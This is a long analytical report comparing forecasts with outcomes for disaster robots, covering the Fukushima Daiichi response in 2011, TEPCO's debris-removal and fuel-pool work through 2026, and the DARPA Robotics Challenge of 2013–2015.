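Workers went in on foot. According to a Macmillan textbook, the first team took 11 minutes to find a valve in the dark, crank it a quarter open and retreat. Radiation then rose so fast that the second team had to turn back. The Japan Times (2014) reported that it reached a level that would give a worker a five-year dose in six minutes, then went off the scale of the team's meter. TEPCO eventually began venting at about 2.30 p.m., and the building exploded about an hour later, according to *The Meltdown That Wasn't*, an early account in Scientific American. Further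 explosions followed at other units over the next three days.

No robot took part in this. Most of the dates below come from *Robot & Remote-Controlled Machine Technology for Response against Accident of Nuclear Power Plants* (Asama, 2012). Hajime Asama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, chaired a task force of researchers that formed on 31 March to advise on robots for the plant.

| Date in 2011 | Days after the tsunami | Event |
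|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 6 | Japan asks the United States for robots |
| 22 March | 11 | Concrete pumps with remotely steered booms start pouring in cooling water |
| 6 April | 26 | Remote-controlled excavators start clearing rubble outdoors |
| 10 April | 30 | A T-Hawk drone starts filming the buildings from above |
| 17 April | 37 | PackBots, small tracked robots, enter Units 1 and 3 |
| 20 June | 101 | The Japanese robot Quince arrives |
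| 24 June | 105 | Quince's first mission fails |
| 23 September | 196 | JAEA's rebuilt robot, JAEA-3, enters Unit 2 |

iRobot, which made the PackBots, caused little of the delay. It sent four robots within 24 hours of arranging the delivery with the Japanese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan looks abroad for high-tech help at Fukushima plant* (2011). They reached Japan less than a week after the earthquake, and iRobot's engineers trained operators the following week. TEPCO then took three more weeks to use them, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*. The robots needed no redesign in that time. iRobot had built about 3,500 PackBots, mostly for American soldiers dealing with bombs.

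TEPCO denied any delay. *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima* (Asama, 2021) describes a chaotic start in which TEPCO could not keep track of the robots on offer and their makers did not know what jobs needed doing. The Robot Report quotes The New York Times on Japan's initial resistance to foreign help. *American robots in Japan highlight nuclear safety myth* (Tobe, 2011) adds that TEPCO picked senior employees for the training, although younger people used to video games learned faster. None of these problems alone explains a three-week delay, but they all had more to do with people and permission than with the robots themselves.

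Quince took longer because it needed changes. Researchers at the Chiba Institute of Technology, Tohoku University and elsewhere had designed it for other kinds of disaster. They had to test whether its electronics could withstand radiation and add a 21-kilogram lead cover. Radio would not work reliably through the thick walls, so they fitted a 450-metre cable. TEPCO then formally requested a water gauge in the flooded basements, which meant more equipment, according to *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants*. Eiji Koyanagi, who led the Chiba team, spent another three weeks training TEPCO's workers. He told The Japan Times that the PackBot had been ready to use, while his own team had to start with basic preparation.

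On its first mission, Quince went down one flight of stairs but could not turn on the narrow landing. The operators gave up after 95 minutes, according to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Robots to the Rescue*.

JAEA-3 was delayed by four months for a different reason. Engineers rebuilt it from an old RESQ robot during May. They had planned to control it from a shielded vehicle beside the building, but learned that radiation there was too high for the operators. People would instead have to carry the equipment in from the neighbouring turbine building, over temporary hoses and through an opening 70 centimetres wide. The engineers divided the system into five loads. The heaviest was the robot itself, which weighed 70 kilograms and took two people to carry.

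Officials and engineers drew different lessons from these delays. *平成２４年度 事業原簿（ファクトシート）* (2012), a fact sheet by Japan's technology development agency, NEDO, attributes the delays to the robots, which it describes as less versatile, less durable and slower to deploy than Western ones with a military record. *Emergency response by robots to Fukushima‐Daiichi accident* (Kawatsuma, Fukushima and Okada, 2012) puts more weight on organisation. Quince's three months of changes support the agency's view, but an organisation like KHG would have found many of the robot's problems in exercises, before an accident. The PackBots' three-week wait also supports the engineers' emphasis on organisation.

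### What the robots did

The PackBots sent back the first video from inside the three reactor buildings and measured radiation, temperature, humidity and oxygen. Later in April they inspected the cooling pipes in Unit 1 to confirm that TEPCO could turn the equipment on. In August one recorded 5 sieverts an hour in a room at Unit 1, a level that could kill a person who stayed for an hour. After a poor start, Quince surveyed the upper floors of Unit 2 until its cable failed on 20 October and left it stranded there.

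Remote-controlled construction machines did the heaviest work, which was outdoors. By November, three construction companies had used excavators and dump trucks to remove about 20,000 cubic metres of rubble, some of it highly radioactive. Japan had used such machines since the eruption of Mount Unzen in 1991. Like the PackBot, they were already in regular use before the accident, which helps to explain why they were among the first to be useful.

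iRobot's larger Warrior robot washed a floor in Unit 3 to reduce radiation, but this had little effect. Kawatsuma counts about 20 robots used before 16 December 2011, when the government declared the accident under control. Many did not finish their jobs, and some never came back. He says the robots' main role was to find out whether workers could enter a place and, if not, to remove what kept them out.

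The three example claims in the first section of this report were that, within 30 days, a ground robot would enter a reactor building, report useful data and change the course of the accident. All three would have failed at Fukushima, though a robot entered a reactor building only a week after the deadline. Asama's list of robot missions inside the reactor buildings up to July 2012 includes surveys, cleaning and moving obstacles, but none in which a robot opened a valve or restored cooling.

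The concrete pumps helped to cool the plant from day 11. Few people who asked where Japan's robots were would have meant pump trucks, but a forecaster who counted them as robots could say that robots had changed the accident's course within two weeks.

### Could a robot have prevented the explosions?

Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, thought a better robot could have done much more. In Robohub's *DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge a practical step forward on the long road* (2013), he argued that the explosions would not have happened if someone had vented the reactors in the first 24 hours. People had tried to vent them, but radiation forced them back.

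To replace the second team at Unit 1, a robot would have had to:

- be at the plant already, or arrive overnight in a region hit by an earthquake and a tsunami, and run without mains power
- have a trained operator in a place where people could safely stay
- get through the doors and find its way in the dark, probably trailing a cable
- identify the right valve and crank it open
- finish between the order at 6.50 a.m. and the explosion at about 3.30 p.m.

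Robots could have done some of this work. Japanese nuclear workers had a limit of 100 millisieverts over five years, so a five-year dose in six minutes means about 1 sievert an hour. The robots of 2001 could withstand ten times that rate, although nobody knows how high the radiation rose after it exceeded the meter's range. The first team needed only 11 minutes, so a robot ten times slower would have taken less than two hours.

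No robot had shown that it could do the job outside a mock-up. Quince failed on a stair landing after three months of preparation. On 27 April a PackBot operator wrote in his blog that he had opened a heavy door with a round knob in training, and that he was apparently the first to do so. After the accident TEPCO specifically requested an arm that could open and close valves, and Honda was still testing it in November.

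A robot could not have saved the hours that workers spent on the blueprints either, since its operator would have needed the same instructions. Asama writes that the German and French emergency teams can reach any nuclear accident within 24 hours, which would have been too late for Unit 1. Asahi Shimbun gives the German target as 12 hours. A team that met it would have arrived by about 3.30 a.m. on 12 March, in time for the attempt to open the valves. A team on either schedule would have had a better chance of helping at the units that exploded later.

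The second half of Pratt's argument, that venting would have prevented the explosions, is also doubtful. TEPCO vented Unit 1 about an hour before it exploded, and Scientific American's early account describes gas building up in the outer building during the venting. Earlier venting might have prevented the explosion by lowering the pressure that was forcing hydrogen out of the containment vessel. But only water could have cooled the fuel, which keeps producing hydrogen as long as it overheats in steam.

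If TEPCO had kept a robot like SWAN and a trained crew at the plant, they would have had perhaps a 7% chance of preventing the explosion at Unit 1. That figure is the product of four rough guesses: a 70% chance that the robot and crew were both fit to work after the tsunami, 40% that the robot then reached the valve in time, 60% that it opened the valve, and 40% that this prevented the explosion. If any one of these steps had been certain, the overall chance would still have been below 20%.

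Tadokoro told Asahi Shimbun that robots in regular use since 2001 would have reduced the workers' burden and radiation exposure. The evidence supports this smaller claim much better, because the robots would only have had to do in March what the PackBots did in April.

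## Fukushima from 2012 to 2026: robots inside the melted reactors

By the end of 2011, robots had filmed parts of the reactor buildings at Fukushima, but none had entered the containment vessels around the reactors. Inside each containment vessel, a steel pressure vessel that holds the nuclear fuel stands on a hollow concrete cylinder called the pedestal. In Units 1 to 3, the fuel melted together with nearby reactor parts, and some of this mixture, which engineers call fuel debris, broke through the bottom of the pressure vessel. The debris is too radioactive for people to approach, so machines have to find and remove it.

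The Japanese government and TEPCO published a schedule for this work, known as the roadmap, in December 2011. The industry ministry (METI)'s *Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap archives* dates the fifth revision to December 2019. Few predictions about disaster robots have dates as specific as the roadmap's.

### The planned dates and the actual ones

In the Nuclear Emergency Response Headquarters' *Mid-and-long-Term Roadmap towards the Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011), the government and TEPCO planned within ten years to start removing debris from one reactor and to empty the spent-fuel pools, where used fuel cools under water high up in the reactor buildings. TEPCO's chart of the plan, *Mid-and-long Term Roadmap*, allowed 20 to 25 years for removing all the debris and 30 to 40 years for the whole job.

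The planners called these dates targets, so the roadmap was a schedule rather than a forecast. They admitted that nobody knew the state of the debris and that the dates might change. But *Long road remains for decommissioning of Fukushima plant* quotes the industry minister, Yukio Edano, telling a news conference that the government had "feasible timelines", which is close to a forecast that TEPCO could meet them.

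The table compares the 2011 dates with events up to early December 2026. Most of the actual dates come from TEPCO's *Outline of Decommissioning, Contaminated Water and Treated Water Management* (2026), World Nuclear News' *Fuel transfer work begins at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2*, and IRID, the research institute that developed many of the robots. Japan's fiscal years start in April.

| Milestone | Plan of December 2011 | Actual date or current plan |
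|---|---|---|
| Start emptying the Unit 4 pool | By the end of 2013 | November 2013 |
| Start emptying the Unit 3 pool | End of 2014 | April 2019 |
| Start emptying the Unit 2 pool | Before December 2021 | June 2026 |
| Start emptying the Unit 1 pool | Before December 2021 | Planned for fiscal 2027 or 2028 |
| Finish emptying the pools | By December 2021 | Planned for 2031 |
| Start removing fuel debris | By December 2021 | September 2024, as a trial |
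| Start large-scale debris removal | No separate date | Planned for fiscal 2037 at the earliest |
| Finish removing debris | 2031 to 2036 | Not before fiscal 2037 |
| Finish decommissioning | 2041 to 2051 | Still planned for 2051 |

TEPCO counts 10 September 2024 as the start of debris removal. That was 12.7 years after the roadmap appeared, about 27% longer than planned. The delay understates the shortfall, because TEPCO also did much less than the planners had intended. In 2011 they wanted to seal the leaks in the containment vessel, flood it, open the reactor from above and remove the debris under water, which blocks radiation. Engineers had removed the debris at Three Mile Island under water in a little over four years.

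The trial in 2024 needed none of those steps. TEPCO pushed a thin tool through the side of the containment vessel and took out less than a gram of debris. If the milestone means removal on the scale the planners had in mind, reaching it will take at least 25 years, two and a half times as long as planned. A forecast of debris removal therefore needs to state an amount as well as a date.

The government first made a big change to the debris removal date in June 2013, when it announced that removal could begin in the first half of fiscal 2020, 18 months earlier than originally planned. One news report was headlined *Removal of nuke fuel debris at Fukushima plant set for 2020*, although IRID labelled the date the "fast case". A summary by Japan's Ministry of the Environment shows alternative plans for Unit 2 with start dates in fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2024, depending partly on whether engineers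 could reuse the damaged building.

The slowest of these plans had removal starting in the first half of fiscal 2024, and the trial did begin then. The match is largely luck, because the plan was for full removal rather than a trial. But engineers in 2013 could imagine a start as late as 2024, while the public heard mainly about 2020.

A later summary from the environment ministry returned to December 2021 as the start date for debris retrieval. In METI's *Mid-and-Long-Term Roadmap* (2019), the government settled the retrieval method for the first reactor. It chose Unit 2 and kept the 2021 date, but delayed the removal of spent fuel from the pools of Units 1 and 2, as the Taipei Times (2019) reported. The trial retrieval began 4.7 years after the revision instead of two. Relative to the time remaining, the 2019 schedule overran by much more than the original, even though the planners had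 eight more years of experience with the site.

TEPCO's *Roadmap on the Way to Decommissioning* attributes the delay from 2021 to 2024 to the COVID-19 pandemic and to work on safety and reliability. Nobody writing a schedule in 2019 could have allowed for the pandemic specifically, but the pandemic can explain only part of the delay, because the robotic arm TEPCO had planned to use was still not ready in 2024.

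### Surveys from 2015 to 2026

TEPCO had to locate the debris before it could plan how to remove it. The first robots entered through pipes about ten centimetres wide. For Unit 1, Hitachi-GE and IRID built a robot that crawled through the pipe as a straight tube, then folded into a U shape to drive on the metal grating inside the containment vessel.

In April 2015 TEPCO planned to send two of these robots around the vessel in opposite directions to film, measure radiation and look for a way down to the basement. The first drove about ten metres before it got stuck in a gap in the grating, and TEPCO cut its cable. The second surveyed the other side, but TEPCO left it inside too after radiation had degraded a camera. Despite the loss of both robots, the mission provided much of the information TEPCO wanted, including that the way down was clear.

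At Unit 2, Toshiba's "scorpion" robot was supposed to drive along a rail onto a platform under the reactor, then raise the camera on its tail. On 9 February 2017, TEPCO first sent in a cleaning robot with a water jet to clear the rail. After about two hours its camera picture darkened, and the operators withdrew it before it had finished. TEPCO blamed radiation, although the dose readings from these missions are disputed. TEPCO still sent in the scorpion a week later. One of its tracks jammed before it reached the platform, and TEPCO cut its cable and abandoned it.

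The inspection of Unit 3 went better. Its containment vessel held about six metres of water, so Toshiba and IRID built a swimming robot about 30 centimetres long to enter the pedestal and look for debris. The robot did so over three days of dives in July 2017 and sent back the first pictures of what was probably solidified fuel debris.

TEPCO then changed its approach at Unit 2. In January 2018 it pushed a telescopic pipe into the pedestal and lowered a camera from the end, which showed pebbles and lumps on the floor. On 13 February 2019 it lowered a device with remotely controlled pincers, as The Verge reported in *Robot squeezes suspected nuclear fuel debris in Fukushima reactor*, to test whether the debris was loose enough to pick up, without bringing any back. The operators could grip and move some of the deposits, but others were harder to handle, according to Marcus (2026), in *A telescoping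 robot retrieves fuel debris*. The test succeeded and gave TEPCO reason to think that a simple gripper could collect a sample.

Underwater robot surveys of the flooded part of Unit 1 in 2022 and 2023 showed that concrete had disappeared from the pedestal, leaving its steel reinforcement bare. In February and March 2024, TEPCO used small drones to inspect the parts above water and planned for a snake-shaped robot to carry their radio relay. Trouble with the snake robot delayed the second half of the survey by two weeks, but the drones then filmed the inside of the pedestal. TEPCO could not tell from the pictures whether the lumps hanging there contained fuel.

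In March 2026 TEPCO flew drones into Unit 3. High water had left only one usable opening, about 140 millimetres wide, according to TEPCO's *Unit 3 PCV Internal Investigation (non-submerged area) using Micro-drones* (2026). The swimming robot had used the same opening nine years earlier. On the first day, TEPCO recorded 50 minutes between take-off and the end of the survey. The drones made 21 flights in all, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026), which cites Asahi Shimbun.

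The video showed a hole in the pressure vessel. TEPCO used the footage to build a three-dimensional model, in which the hole is up to about three metres across, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). Kommersant writes that TEPCO plans to remove debris through the hole, so information from the flights could change how the later work is done.

TEPCO used a different route to look inside Unit 2's pressure vessel. Its *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026), published in April, describes threading a fibre-optic camera through an old water-gauge pipe and measuring up to about 70 gray an hour. These were the first radiation measurements inside any of the melted reactors, according to Xinhua's *'Extremely high' radiation inside Fukushima nuclear plant's reactor* (2026). The 2011 planners had wanted to finish testing technology for this kind of inspection by the middle of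 fiscal 2019, more than six years earlier.

Devices that swam, flew or hung from a pipe did better than robots that drove. All three robots that TEPCO left behind in 2015 and 2017 ran on tracks, and two got stuck on the surface they were driving on. The later teams had better pictures of what lay ahead, so the comparison is not quite fair. A swimming robot also needs water, and a drone small enough to fit through the opening can carry little more than a camera. Still, a forecaster could have predicted the results of these surveys better from what the robot would have to drive over than from how advanced it was.

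### The first 0.9 gram

For the first retrieval, TEPCO used a telescopic device instead of the delayed arm. It resembled a fishing rod, with a gripper hanging from the end. Workers outside the containment vessel pushed it in with a series of pipes. TEPCO planned to collect no more than three grams for laboratory analysis.

TEPCO stopped the first attempt on 22 August 2024, before the device had entered the containment vessel, because workers had put the pipes in the wrong order. It started again on 10 September. The gripper picked up a piece of debris within days, but the cameras at the tip then stopped sending pictures, and TEPCO had to withdraw the device and replace them. The first fragment came out in November, almost two months after 10 September, which TEPCO counts as the start.

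The second attempt, in April 2025, retrieved a fragment that weighed 0.187 gram and measured about five millimetres by four, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO releases initial analysis of Fukushima-2 fuel debris sample* (2025). The two fragments together weighed about 0.9 gram, so the first weighed roughly 0.7 gram.

The gripper worked both times. Human error and camera problems caused the delays in 2024, and people had to solve both at the site. The samples help engineers design cutting tools and storage containers by showing what the debris is made of, but they are very little help in estimating how fast a robot could remove debris in bulk. To do that work, TEPCO would need a machine that can reach much more of the pedestal, cut stuck debris and run for months.

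### The 22-metre arm

The robotic arm is a step towards such a machine. Since 2017, IRID (2026) has been working on the technology to survey Unit 2 in detail. The finished arm has 18 axes of movement, is 22 metres long and weighs 4.6 tonnes. It entered the containment vessel on 2 October 2026, after four postponements, according to the Yomiuri Shimbun report *福島第一原発２号機 新装置「ロボットアーム」で内部調査を開始* (2026).

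Under the 2019 roadmap, the arm should have started retrieving debris by the end of 2021. It entered the reactor almost five years late and has not yet collected any. By using the telescopic device first, TEPCO could record the start of debris removal two years before the arm was in place.

The arm is stored folded in a sealed box almost nine metres long. To enter the reactor, it unfolds through a pipe with only 10 to 20 millimetres to spare, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). A telescopic section then lowers a long rod with a tool at its tip towards the pedestal floor. A two-armed manipulator inside the box changes the tools and cameras and puts the samples into containers.

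Operators in a remote control room use a mouse to run movements that engineers programmed in advance and tested on a full-size copy of the pipe. They watch the arm on camera and in a virtual model of the reactor. They don't steer each joint by hand, but this is not quite supervised autonomy, because the robot doesn't plan its own movements.

Several small faults held the arm up, even after it had finished its main tests on the mock-up in February 2025:

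- By then some parts had aged, and TEPCO replaced them along with similar ones.
- The cameras failed to show the radiation resistance that their manufacturer had specified, and TEPCO could not obtain spares. It switched to a model that it had used before.
- Water seeped into a connector and interrupted communications, so TEPCO sealed it.
- In July 2026, with the arm already installed at Unit 2, the brake on one joint would not release. TEPCO had fitted new motors and gears to the joints during maintenance and had tested them, but it concluded that this motor needed replacing.

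These faults all appeared before the arm reached the debris or the inside of the reactor, so a forecaster who considered only the difficulty of the task there would have missed them. Each fault was minor, but engineers had to find it, fix it and test again before they could send a 4.6-tonne machine through such a tight opening.

TEPCO has prepared for faults inside the reactor better than it did in 2015 and 2017. It expects the new cameras to wear out before the work ends, so the manipulator will replace them. Tests confirmed that the operators can withdraw the arm even if every camera on it fails. If the tip jams, TEPCO will cut it off, recover the rest of the arm and end the survey. If the whole arm gets stuck, the company would consider cutting it free, which it says would take a long time.

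The arm's first job is to cut away obstacles with a jet of water and abrasive grit. These include rails from the system the scorpion was driving along when it jammed. Clearing the obstacles and scanning the space in 3D should take three to four months, and the whole programme about six. Jiji Press's *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that TEPCO expects to start collecting debris in 2027 and to get several grams. The Yomiuri report gives a deadline of March 2027, the end of the fiscal year.

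If the preparations go to plan, they will end in January or early February, leaving about two months for sampling. TEPCO was still considering how to deal with the jammed brake on 30 July, nine weeks before the arm went in. Another fault of that size would probably delay the sampling past March, but not past the end of 2027.

### From grams to 880 tonnes

The three reactors contain an estimated 880 tonnes of debris, of which TEPCO has removed about a billionth. Removing several more grams would still leave almost all of it in place, but the arm's three-dimensional scans may help engineers design larger equipment.

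TEPCO has worked out a method for large-scale debris removal only for Unit 3. In July 2025 it reported that the preparations would take 12 to 15 years. According to Jiji Press' *15 Years On: Fukushima N-Plant Decommissioning by 2051 Unlikely* (2026), the company therefore moved the start from the early 2030s to fiscal 2037 at the earliest, and had only just begun to consider Units 1 and 2 in earnest. The original chart had all the debris out of all three reactors by 2036 at the latest, before the new start date for Unit 3.

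Akira Ono, who heads decommissioning at TEPCO, nevertheless told Jiji Press that he saw no need to change the 2051 goal (*15 Years On: TEPCO to Keep Goal of Decommissioning Fukushima Plant in 2051*, 2026). Toyoshi Fuketa, a former head of Japan's nuclear regulator who now oversees decommissioning at a state-backed fund, has said he doubted the date from the start.

The roadmap's figures support Fuketa. In 2011 the planners expected a single reactor to take more than 20 years, including over four years for the debris and about 15 for ordinary demolition. If work at Unit 3 starts in April 2037 and takes 20 years, it will end in 2057. Even if work started at all three reactors in April 2037, debris removal alone would require taking out about 60 tonnes a year, or more than 160 kilograms a day, to clear 880 tonnes by the end of 2051. TEPCO could still declare the work finished in 2051 if it settled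 for less than full demolition, but that would be a different goal from the 2011 roadmap's.

Better robots could shorten some of this, and Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that the government and TEPCO plan to develop AI-controlled ones for the clean-up. But much of the preparation is building and clearing, and in March 2026 TEPCO had not yet decided how to manage the debris after removal.

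### Emptying the fuel pools

Remote machines have done better with the spent-fuel pools. Most of the fuel in them is intact, in assemblies of known shape and weight, and operators can see it through the water. Crews at Unit 4 began removing fuel on schedule in November 2013 and finished in December 2014, when planners had allowed about two years. This is weak evidence about robots, however, because radiation at Unit 4 was low enough for people to work beside the pool.

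Unit 3 is a fairer test because radiation there required remote operation. The 2011 planners noted that nobody had experience of handling faults or distorted fuel remotely. They aimed to start removing fuel by the end of 2014 and take two to three years. They badly underestimated the preparation, and clearing rubble delayed the start until April 2019. Removing all 566 assemblies then took 22 months, slightly less than they had planned.

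Radiation on the floor that holds Unit 2's fuel pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). At the higher rate, a worker would reach the five-year limit of 100 millisieverts in 20 hours. Operators therefore control the crane from a separate building some distance away, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They lift the four-metre fuel assemblies one at a time into a heavy metal container inside the pool. Another crane lifts the full container out, and a trailer takes it to a shared pool elsewhere at the plant.

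Fuel removal at the No. 2 reactor started on 2 June 2026, years later than originally planned but within the fiscal 2024 to 2026 window in TEPCO's revised schedule. By 17 August the operators had removed all 28 unused assemblies and seven of the 587 spent ones, according to *TEPCO Starts Removing Spent Fuel from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor* (Jiji Press, 2026). TEPCO planned to pause in October to check the equipment and make room in the shared pool. In November, workers told reporters that the job was going smoothly and that they had practised repeatedly on dummy assemblies of almost the same shape and weight (*Fuel Removal at Fukushima Reactor Going Smoothly*, Jiji Press, 2026).

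Wreckage from the hydrogen explosion still covers the upper floors of Unit 1, and 392 spent fuel assemblies lie in the pool below, according to *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris* (Suzuki, 2026). TEPCO had to build a large cover over the building before clearing the wreckage. It had planned to finish the cover around fiscal 2023, then by about summer 2025, and completed it in January 2026, according to METI.

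TEPCO hopes to empty the Unit 2 pool by March 2029. At Unit 3, operators removed an average of about 26 fuel assemblies a month. At that rate, removing the 580 spent assemblies left at Unit 2 in mid-August 2026 would take a little under two years, leaving about nine months for pauses and repairs. There is no comparable record for estimating how quickly debris can be removed.

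## The DARPA Robotics Challenge, 2012 to 2015

DARPA set up its Robotics Challenge to develop robots that could work in buildings and with tools designed for people, doing jobs like opening the vent valves at Fukushima. It offered a $2 million prize and up to $32 million for related research, according to the CCC Blog, which covers computing research. Teams competed in a simulation in June 2013, in the Trials with real robots in December 2013, and in the Finals in June 2015.

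Before each stage, DARPA or the contest's manager, Gill Pratt, told the public what to expect of the robots. DARPA then published the scores. Forecasts about disaster robots seldom get such a clear test, although DARPA chose the tasks and changed them during the contest.

### What DARPA asked for in 2012

DARPA published its call for teams on 10 April 2012. Hizook (2012), a robotics news site, reproduced the list of eight likely events. A robot would drive a utility vehicle, cross rubble, clear debris from an entrance, open a door, climb an industrial ladder, break through a concrete panel with a tool, find and close a valve near a leaking pipe, and replace a component such as a cooling pump. DARPA wanted people without expert training to be able to control the robot, even over a slow and unreliable link.

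DARPA set the list as a programme goal and did not claim that anyone would achieve all of it. Pratt's earliest forecast was pessimistic. Kent Massey of the robot maker HDT Robotics took notes at a briefing Pratt gave shortly before the call. According to those notes, DARPA would run the contest twice, a year apart, and very probably no robot would succeed the first time.

John Nagle, a Hizook reader who had entered DARPA's 2005 race for driverless cars, made a more detailed forecast in a comment that went through the tasks one by one. He thought that turning a valve should not be too hard, that climbing a ladder was mostly a mechanical problem, and that an operator could more or less drive the vehicle remotely. But no robot had ever climbed into an open vehicle, and he expected replacing the pump to be really difficult. A robot would have to undo pipe connections, mounting bolts and electrical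 connections, and researchers had struggled with threaded fasteners outside factories for more than 40 years.

DARPA never tested the robots on either of the tasks Nagle had doubts about. By the Trials it had replaced the pump with a fire hose, the eighth task listed in *DARPA Robotics Challenge* (Pratt, 2014). At the Finals, the teams seated their robots in the vehicle. Without inside information, Nagle had split the mission into tasks and asked which of them a robot had done before.

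### The Trials of December 2013

A few days before the Trials, Pratt compared the robots to a one-year-old child in walking and grasping, and said they were much further behind in brainpower (DARPA, *DRC Trials 2013 Countdown*, 2013). In a DARPA video, he said maybe no team would score even half the points, though he thought some would do "moderately well".

Sixteen teams competed over two days at a racetrack in Florida. Each robot had one 30-minute attempt at each of eight tasks. A task was worth up to four points, so a perfect score was 32. Vision Systems Design's *Google's Schaft humanoid robot wins DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists the tasks, which included passing through three doors, closing three valves, removing ten pieces of debris and cutting pieces out of a wall with a cordless drill. The robots could draw power through a cord, and safety lines caught them when they fell.

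Schaft, a Japanese company that Google had recently bought, won with 27 points. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) scored 20, Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue 18 and MIT 16. Four teams therefore scored at least half the available points. "The event exceeded my expectations multiple, multiple times over," Pratt told the closing ceremony (DARPA, 2013). He added that he had said at the start he would be thrilled if even one team scored half.

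Pratt's forecast was too low, but he said "maybe" instead of giving a probability, so nobody can calculate how far off he was. DARPA also designed the tasks and the scoring, and slightly stricter scoring would have left MIT, and perhaps others, below half the available points. Pratt underestimated the best teams more than the field as a whole, since the typical team did much worse than the leaders. The average score was just under 10 points, half the teams scored 8 or fewer, and three scored nothing.

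Results also varied greatly by task. At least six teams earned full marks for the valves. DARPA considered driving the hardest task, and the team it recognised as the best at driving earned only one point out of four. Several of the leading teams did not try it at all. On the ladder, robots that could walk with their knees pointing backwards did very well and the others had a lot of trouble, according to Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*

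### What DARPA expected of the Finals

Before the Trials, DARPA wrote on the contest's website that it expected robots to show "roughly the competence of a two-year-old child" by the Finals. By this it meant that a robot would carry out simple commands by itself, such as "Clear the debris in front of you" or "Close the valve", while a person told it which tasks to do and in what order. Of all DARPA's public statements about the contest, this came closest to a checkable forecast, because it specified an event, a job and the human help allowed. But DARPA had not yet set the date or place of the Finals, and it did not say how many of the robots would reach this level.

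After the Trials, Pratt set three goals for the Finals: robots that fell less often and survived when they did, robots that worked without cables, and more autonomy. The rules announced in June 2014 followed from these goals. Robots would have no power cords, data cables or safety lines, would have to get up without help if they fell, and would have about one hour for all the tasks instead of four. DARPA (2014) also said it would degrade the connection between robots and operators.

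Schaft, whose robot had the highest score at the Trials with 27 points, withdrew from the Finals to work on its first commercial product. Anyone who had based a forecast for the Finals on that score had to start again.

Pratt's statements became more cautious as the Finals approached. He told a press conference that the robots were "very far from fieldable systems" that could go to a disaster such as the recent earthquake in Nepal. Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Inspires Better Emergency-Response Robots* (2015) also described fully functioning robot responders as many years away.

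### The Finals of June 2015

The Finals took place on 5 and 6 June 2015 at a fairground in Pomona, California. Sources give different numbers of teams because 25 qualified but only 23 appear in DARPA's final standings. Each team could make one run a day, and its better run counted.

The table compares the tasks in the 2012 call with those at the two events. Most details of the Finals come from Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*.

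| Call of April 2012 | Trials, 2013 | Finals, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Drive a utility vehicle | Drive a course and get out | Drive, then get out (scored as two tasks) |
| Cross rubble | Cross three stretches of rough terrain | Cross cinder blocks or get past eight pieces of debris |
| Clear debris from an entrance | Remove ten pieces of debris and go through | Combined with the task above |
| Open a door and enter | Go through three doors | Go through one door |
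| Climb an industrial ladder | Climb a ladder | Climb four stairs |
| Break through a concrete panel | Cut pieces out of a wall | Cut a small hole in drywall |
| Find and close a valve near a leaking pipe | Close three valves | Turn one valve a full circle |
| Replace a part such as a cooling pump | Carry and connect a fire hose | Surprise task: pull down a switch or move a plug |

The 2015 course no longer included the ladder, the concrete panel or the pump. The plug in the surprise task had no prongs, and magnets held it in place. Teams could also modify the vehicle to suit their robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Welcome to the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, written the day before the event, called the course "shorter than we expected".

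Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) write in *NimbRo Rescue* that DARPA dropped one manipulation task and merged two terrain tasks shortly before the Finals. Their University of Bonn team had planned to neglect driving in favour of manipulation and had no car to practise with. These changes made driving a larger part of the score, so the team rebuilt its robot's legs to fit the car and finished with only days to spare.

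But the conditions were much harder than at the Trials. DARPA removed the cables and safety lines and limited the communications link to imitate a damaged site. Operators could never send more than 9,600 bits a second to the robot. While the robot was outdoors, they could receive 300 million bits a second, enough for live video. Once it went indoors, that rate also fell to 9,600, apart from one-second bursts at full speed. Between bursts, the Bonn operators worked from one picture a second, 160 by 120 pixels. The bursts became more frequent during the run, and after 45 minutes the full receiving rate returned for good. A slow team could therefore finish its indoor tasks over a good link, which a real disaster would not guarantee.

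Three teams completed all eight tasks. Team KAIST, from South Korea, won in 44 minutes and 28 seconds with its robot DRC-Hubo. IHMC took 50 minutes and 26 seconds, and Tartan Rescue took 55 minutes and 15 seconds. The Bonn team completed seven tasks in 34 minutes and came fourth. Ten of the 23 teams completed more than half the tasks, and four scored nothing.

Teams at the Finals earned about half the available points on average, compared with 30% at the Trials. The tasks and conditions were different, and each team had a second chance at the Finals, so the increase doesn't measure progress. Rankings are easier to compare. IHMC, Tartan Rescue and RoboSimian, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, finished second, third and fifth at both events, while KAIST rose from a tie for ninth to first. A forecaster who relied on the Trials would have named most of the strong teams but missed the winner.

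DARPA's forecast comparing the robots to a two-year-old mostly failed. Many robots turned the valve, but operators did much of the work that DARPA had expected the robots to do on their own. Before the event, Pratt described the robots to reporters as "mostly puppets with a little bit of smarts in them", according to The Guardian. One of DARPA's original aims was for people with little training to be able to control the robots, but the contest did not show that they could, because team members were the operators.

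### Falls and resets

DARPA's *Robots Elicit Cheers, Gasps and Groans* (2015) reported after the first day that "robot after robot teetered and fell." One humanoid collapsed in the opening seconds, and another fell while getting out of the vehicle and leaked a pool of oil. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, reports that most of the humanoids fell at some point and that none of those that walked on two legs got up again.

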